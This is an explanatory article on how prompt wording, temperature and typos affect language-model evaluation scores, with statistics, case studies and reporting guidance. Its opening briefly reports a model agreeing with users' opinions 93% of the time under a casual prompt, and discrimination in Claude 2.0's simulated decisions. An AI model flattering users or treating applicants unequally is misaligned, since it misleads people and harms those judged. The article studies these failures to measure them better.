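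*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model agreed with opinions on contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual conversation with a friend, 5% of the time when it assigned no role, and 2% of the time when it told the model to be an expert giving an honest assessment. These prompts ask for different behaviour, so the change isn't a failure of robustness. But reporting only the 93% as the model's rate of sycophancy would be misleading, because that figure depends on the casual prompt as much as on the model.

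Sometimes wording changes the size of a behaviour but not its direction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this, using Anthropic's Claude 2.0. A language model drafted 96 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. The researchers reviewed them and kept 70, in which "yes" was always good for the applicant. Filling in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 prompts.

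For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability p that the next token was "yes" instead of "no", and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is how much higher its log odds are, on average, than those for a 60-year-old white man. Differences in percentage points can mislead when nearly everyone gets a "yes", because a score of 1.0 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. If a sloppier prompt made "yes" more likely for all applicants, the gap in percentage points could shrink while the bias in log odds stayed the same.

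Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and applicants who weren't white, and disadvantaged applicants over 60. They then had a language model rewrite the prompts in six styles. One was a "sloppy" version with typos, lower-case letters and missing words. Others used the first person, a formal list of facts or emotional language. The direction of the bias was the same in every style, but emotional language made it larger and the formal list made it smaller.

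The researchers tried to reduce the bias by adding instructions to the prompt, for example that discrimination was illegal, and some of these brought the average score down to about 0.15. But the scores differed about as much between writing styles as between remedies, so a company that tested a remedy on formal prompts couldn't assume that the remaining bias would be equally small with emotional ones.

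Rare behaviour is harder to measure than an average bias, because a tester may never use the wording that triggers it. Suppose one wording in 50 always makes model A give dangerous advice and the other 49 never do, while model B gives dangerous advice 2% of the time under every wording. Both have an average rate of 2%. A tester who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure in model B, but a 2% chance of seeing one in model A. If the tester instead draws 100 wordings at random and runs each once, the chance is 87% for both models.

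A model can pass a test with 100 wordings and still be unsafe. If 3% of all wordings caused a failure, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. At that rate, a service that receives a million differently worded messages a day would produce about 30,000 failures daily.

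## How to design and report a robustness check

A company that runs a homework-help site wants to buy the better of two models. On a benchmark of 1,000 science questions, model A scores 72% and model B scores 68%, each with one prompt, one temperature and one run. Before the company relies on that lead, a tester should check whether model A still scores higher with other questions, other prompt wordings and a second run.

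### Deciding which prompts count

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a larger margin of error, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

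The tester faces the same choice with prompts. If the company will put every question into one fixed template, the tester needs to test only that template. If students write their own requests, the score should reflect the mix of forms they use. The tester could sort a sample of real messages by form and write ten templates in similar proportions, perhaps three commands, three information questions, two statements and two fragments.

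The tester should settle this list before running either model. If equivalent prompts have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, someone who tries ten of them and reports only the best will overstate the average by about 3 points. (The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, on average.)

The next step is to confirm that the variants ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires the task, item content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same. A test on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU shows how much the answer format can matter. With four prompts, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction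 to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off at the length limit. Keeping that prompt and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%.

Human readers should also check a random sample of the questions with typos or free rewordings, without seeing the models' replies. If they find no damaged question among 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which matters when the effect under study is only 2 or 3 percentage points.

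### How many questions, prompts and runs

Averaging over n items, m prompts and r runs of each combination gives a score whose variance is approximately

item variance / n + prompt variance / m + item-by-prompt variance / (nm) + run variance / (nmr)

Item variance measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and prompt variance measures how much the prompts differ in their average scores. Item-by-prompt variance is large when a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others. Run variance measures how much the results differ between identical runs. Messing uses a longer version with terms for temperature and LLM judges, which reduces to roughly this one when the temperature and judges stay fixed.

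With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 70%, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.45 points. If accuracy also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard error for one prompt is √(1.45² + 2²), or about 2.5 points. Adding questions can't bring it below 2 points, because it doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

More prompts do reduce it, and they needn't cost more. The tester can divide the 1,000 questions at random among ten prompts, so that each question still runs once:

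| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one prompt | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt | 10,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 questions divided among ten prompts | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 questions, each with all ten prompts | 10,000 | 1.4 points |

The last row assumes that differences between questions account for 0.15 of the total variance of 0.21, and that the item-by-prompt and run terms account for the rest. Running every question with every prompt adds little precision here and takes ten times as many model calls, but it is the only one of these designs that shows which answers change when the prompt changes.

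The formula treats each prompt as a template that applies to every question. If a program instead rewords or misspells each question separately, the accidental effects of individual edits belong mostly to the item-by-prompt term and average out as the number of questions grows. The average loss from typos remains, and this is the quantity the tester wants to measure.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow when testers ignore the prompt term. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. With 100 matches, 95% confidence intervals based on one LLM judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around a result specific to one judge and one prompt. Judges varied as well as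 prompts in this test, so wording was only part of the problem.

The best way to divide a limited number of model calls depends on the sizes of the four variances, which the tester can estimate from a pilot study. On MMLU, where prompts mattered little, Messing's method used calls on new questions first and added prompts only after it had used all 200 questions. Repeating each question three times with a single prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this method.

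A pilot needs repeated runs of identical prompts. A design with one run per combination, as in Brittlebench, "cannot compute its own noise floor", according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses three. The tester should also shuffle the prompts and run them over the same period. Otherwise a change in the provider's service could affect one prompt but not another and look like an effect of wording.

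### Testing the lead instead of the two scores

If a prompt lowers two models' scores by 3 points each, the difference between their scores stays the same. Both models should therefore answer the same questions with the same prompts, and the tester should calculate the error of the difference directly.

Suppose that A alone is right on 12% of the questions and B alone on 8%. The lead is 4 points, with a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.04²) / 1,000), or 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8, so A seems to be better. But this interval covers only the prompt that the tester used. If A's lead has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the error rises to 2.4 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8, which includes no lead at all. With ten prompts, the error falls to at most 1.5 points and the interval to about 1 to 7. (It should be slightly wider in practice, because the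 tester has to estimate the 2 points from only ten prompts.)

*Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly argues that when an LLM judge favours one system over another, researchers can remove the resulting error by using more judges, but not by using more items.

Allowing for this kind of variation can change how clearly a leaderboard separates models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Its published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Among 17 ranked models, the intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A harness changes much more than the prompt's wording, so this result doesn't measure prompt sensitivity alone.

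### Changing one factor, then several

To learn why a score changes, the tester should first vary wording, temperature and spelling separately, then try some combinations, because the separate effects may not add up. For example, a typo might lower the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%. Greedy decoding would still choose that answer every time, but accuracy when sampling at a temperature of 1 would fall by 30 percentage points.

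The simplest test for an interaction between typos and temperature uses four conditions. For example, a model might score 80% normally, 77% with typos, 78% at a higher temperature and 71% with both. If the separate losses of 3 and 2 points simply added up, the score with both would be 75%, so the interaction lowers it by another 4 points. Small interactions are easy to miss because, if the four scores are independent, measuring an interaction takes twice as many questions as measuring a simple difference with the same precision.

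Testing every combination quickly gets expensive. Ten wordings, three temperatures and three typo rates, with five runs of each combination, would require 450 replies to each question. In a safety test, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A tester with a limited budget should choose combinations that users often produce, such as fragments with typos at the default temperature.

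### What one prompt hid in an audit of small models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran 15 open-weight models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They used five prompts, the same 500 items for each benchmark, and greedy decoding. Their main results cover ten instruction-tuned models.

One prompt for ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, asked the model to think step by step and give its letter on the last line. The scoring program looked first at the opening character of the reply, which was often the start of a word such as "Let" or "The". The researchers then rescored the same replies in two ways. One searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer: B". The other added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and made the model choose a letter. The percentages of correct answers were:

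| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Step by step, original scoring | Step by step, text search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

Under the original scoring, Gemma moved from last place to first and Qwen from first to fourth. A tester who used only this prompt would have concluded that Gemma was better than Qwen. Even the text search put Qwen last, because some of its replies repeated a letter until they reached the length limit, and the search picked up the wrong letter. Only the forced letter restored Qwen's lead. The tester should therefore read a sample of each model's replies under each prompt, especially those marked wrong, and save every reply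 in full. Karmakar and Chatterjee had saved the replies, so they could apply the text search without rerunning the models.

They left the step-by-step prompt out of their measure of sensitivity, which is the gap between a model's best and worst scores with the other four prompts. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | MNLI (inference) | AG News (news topics) | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
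|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
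| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance, since a 70% score on 500 items has a standard error of 2 points. But they probably include scoring failures. A gap of 91.6 points on SST-2 means that DeepSeek-R1-7B scored at most 8.4% with one prompt, when guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. This model normally reasons before it answers, and the test limited replies to 32 tokens, so it may often have reached the limit before naming a label. One of the four prompts also contained three worked examples, so some of the gaps may reflect a real benefit from that extra information.

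Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between a model's size and its sensitivity. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

The researchers also asked five of the models how confident they were in their answers. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The prompt could also affect whether a model gave a usable figure. With one wording, Mistral gave a confidence figure that the program could read on only 0.2% of SST-2 items, a failure that averaging over all the prompts would have hidden.

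### Average, range or worst case

The average over prompts is the right figure for typical use if common forms of request get more weight than rare ones. For the homework site, the company should compare the models' weighted averages and look at the interval around the difference.

The range from the worst prompt's score to the best shows how far a score can move, but it tends to grow with the number of prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the expected range is 4.7 points with five prompts and 7.5 with twenty. A paper that reports a range should therefore also report the number of prompts, the standard deviation and the noise floor.

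The worst case matters when a single failure could do serious harm, as in medical advice. It can mean either the score under the worst single prompt or the share of items that the model gets right under every prompt, and these figures can be very different. In the earlier example with four items and four variants, every variant scored 50%, so the score under the worst prompt was also 50%. The model got only one of the four items right under every variant, so the second figure was 25%.

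*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures this difference with

1 − (gap between the best and worst prompts' averages) / (average gap between the best and worst prompts on each item)

In the four-item example, the first gap is 0 and the second is 0.5, so the result is 1. All the variation comes from particular combinations of prompt and item, and no prompt is better overall. In the study's tests, such combinations accounted for 54% of the variation on average.

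The prompt that scores worst in a test may have scored low partly by chance. Rerunning it on new questions gives a fairer estimate of how bad it is.

### Official guidance on reporting

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and asked for comments by 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

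The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft, is aimed at outside evaluators, and often refers them to the draft for detail. It tells testers to record and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that results vary even at temperature zero. It also asks them to report reasoning effort, the model version and provider, the prompt templates and the scoring settings, and to keep complete logs. It suggests the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

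The network recommends running several trials of each item to measure sampling variation, but it doesn't recommend testing several equivalent wordings. A tester who follows this advice could still publish a score from one prompt, with a misleadingly narrow interval that leaves out variation from wording.

The network's guidance is more useful on whether two models should have the same prompt. Both models should always be scored the same way. Their prompts should also be the same when the tester wants to know how a particular prompt performs, but may differ when the tester wants to know the most each model can do. In that case, the tester should tune the prompts on one set of items and report results on another. The network says that using the same items for tuning and reporting is one of the most common and most serious mistakes. A fair comparison of A and B would also give both models the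 same amount of tuning.

The company's tester might then report that A scored 72% and B 68% across ten prompts, that the interval for the difference was 1 to 7 points, and that A scored higher than B with nine of the ten. The report should include the ten prompts, the sampling settings, the scoring rule and the share of answers that changed when the same prompt was run again.

### Can developers make models less sensitive?

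Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared five ways of making models less sensitive to formatting choices such as separators, capital letters and option labels. They tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten formats per task.

The most successful method, Batch Calibration, corrects a model's general preference for certain labels. It averages each label's log probability over a batch of items and subtracts that average from the label's log probability on each item. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% on one item, or log probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92. If the batch averages are −0.29 and −1.39, the corrected values are −0.22 and 0.47, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The method raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly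 narrowed the gap between formats for six.

Batch Calibration needs no training, so it doesn't depend on having seen a format before. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common. In a test where one label was correct for 90% of the items, its results worsened more than those of any other method. It also needs label probabilities and a batch of similar items, so it is unsuitable for a chat with one user.

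The other methods did less well:

- Template Ensembles averages the label probabilities from several formats. It narrowed the gap for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the average.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probabilities change when a program replaces random tokens. It ranked last of the methods compared on a measure of classification quality.
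- Further training on varied formats used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. This raised accuracy considerably but narrowed the gap for only one model.
- Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers to that training made the gap wider and accuracy lower than training without the penalty.

New combinations of familiar formatting details hardly affected the LoRA-trained models, but the training had added little robustness to lose. When the training data came from another source, the trained models were less accurate than untrained models given two worked examples.

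For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers combined the answers from several formats by voting. On ten tasks, this cut the average gap from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, with almost no change in accuracy. Voting works without access to probabilities, but each extra format requires another model call.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested training methods on larger changes of wording. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not covered in training. This is a strict test of unseen prompts because the tasks were new too. The simplest effective method was to train on many templates but use only one in each batch of examples. For Llama 3.2-1B, this raised the ROUGE-L score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. But for Llama 3.1-8B, several methods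 that used many templates lowered the score with the worst template.

The gap between the best and worst prompts remained at 40 to 57% of performance with every method. A consistency penalty made both Llama models' outputs more alike across prompts on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. The tests mostly involved short answers, and ROUGE-L can penalise a correct answer for using different words, so part of the remaining gap may come from scoring.

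Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* looks for the cause of prompt sensitivity in the training updates. Different templates for the same example often call for opposite changes to a weight, and ordinary training averages those changes. If three templates call for changes of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, the average is only +0.1. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest changes for each template. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If the first step keeps all three changes, the result here is +0.4. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size.

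On datasets held out of training, these methods nearly halved the variation in an item's score across templates, with little loss of average accuracy. This result applied to models whose weights were all trainable. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's companion experiments, those were only the two smallest models. Variation can also fall because a model gets an item wrong under every template, so the thesis separately reports results for items the model solved at least once.

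Rewriting the prompt can make a model's answers less sensitive to paraphrasing without any training. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose new prompts for extracting information from medical records. They chose among these using a combined score for accuracy and how rarely paraphrases changed the answer. Across tasks and models, paraphrasing then changed the answers less often, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. As the paper describes it, the procedure chose prompts using the evaluation set, so the gains still need testing on new records and paraphrases.
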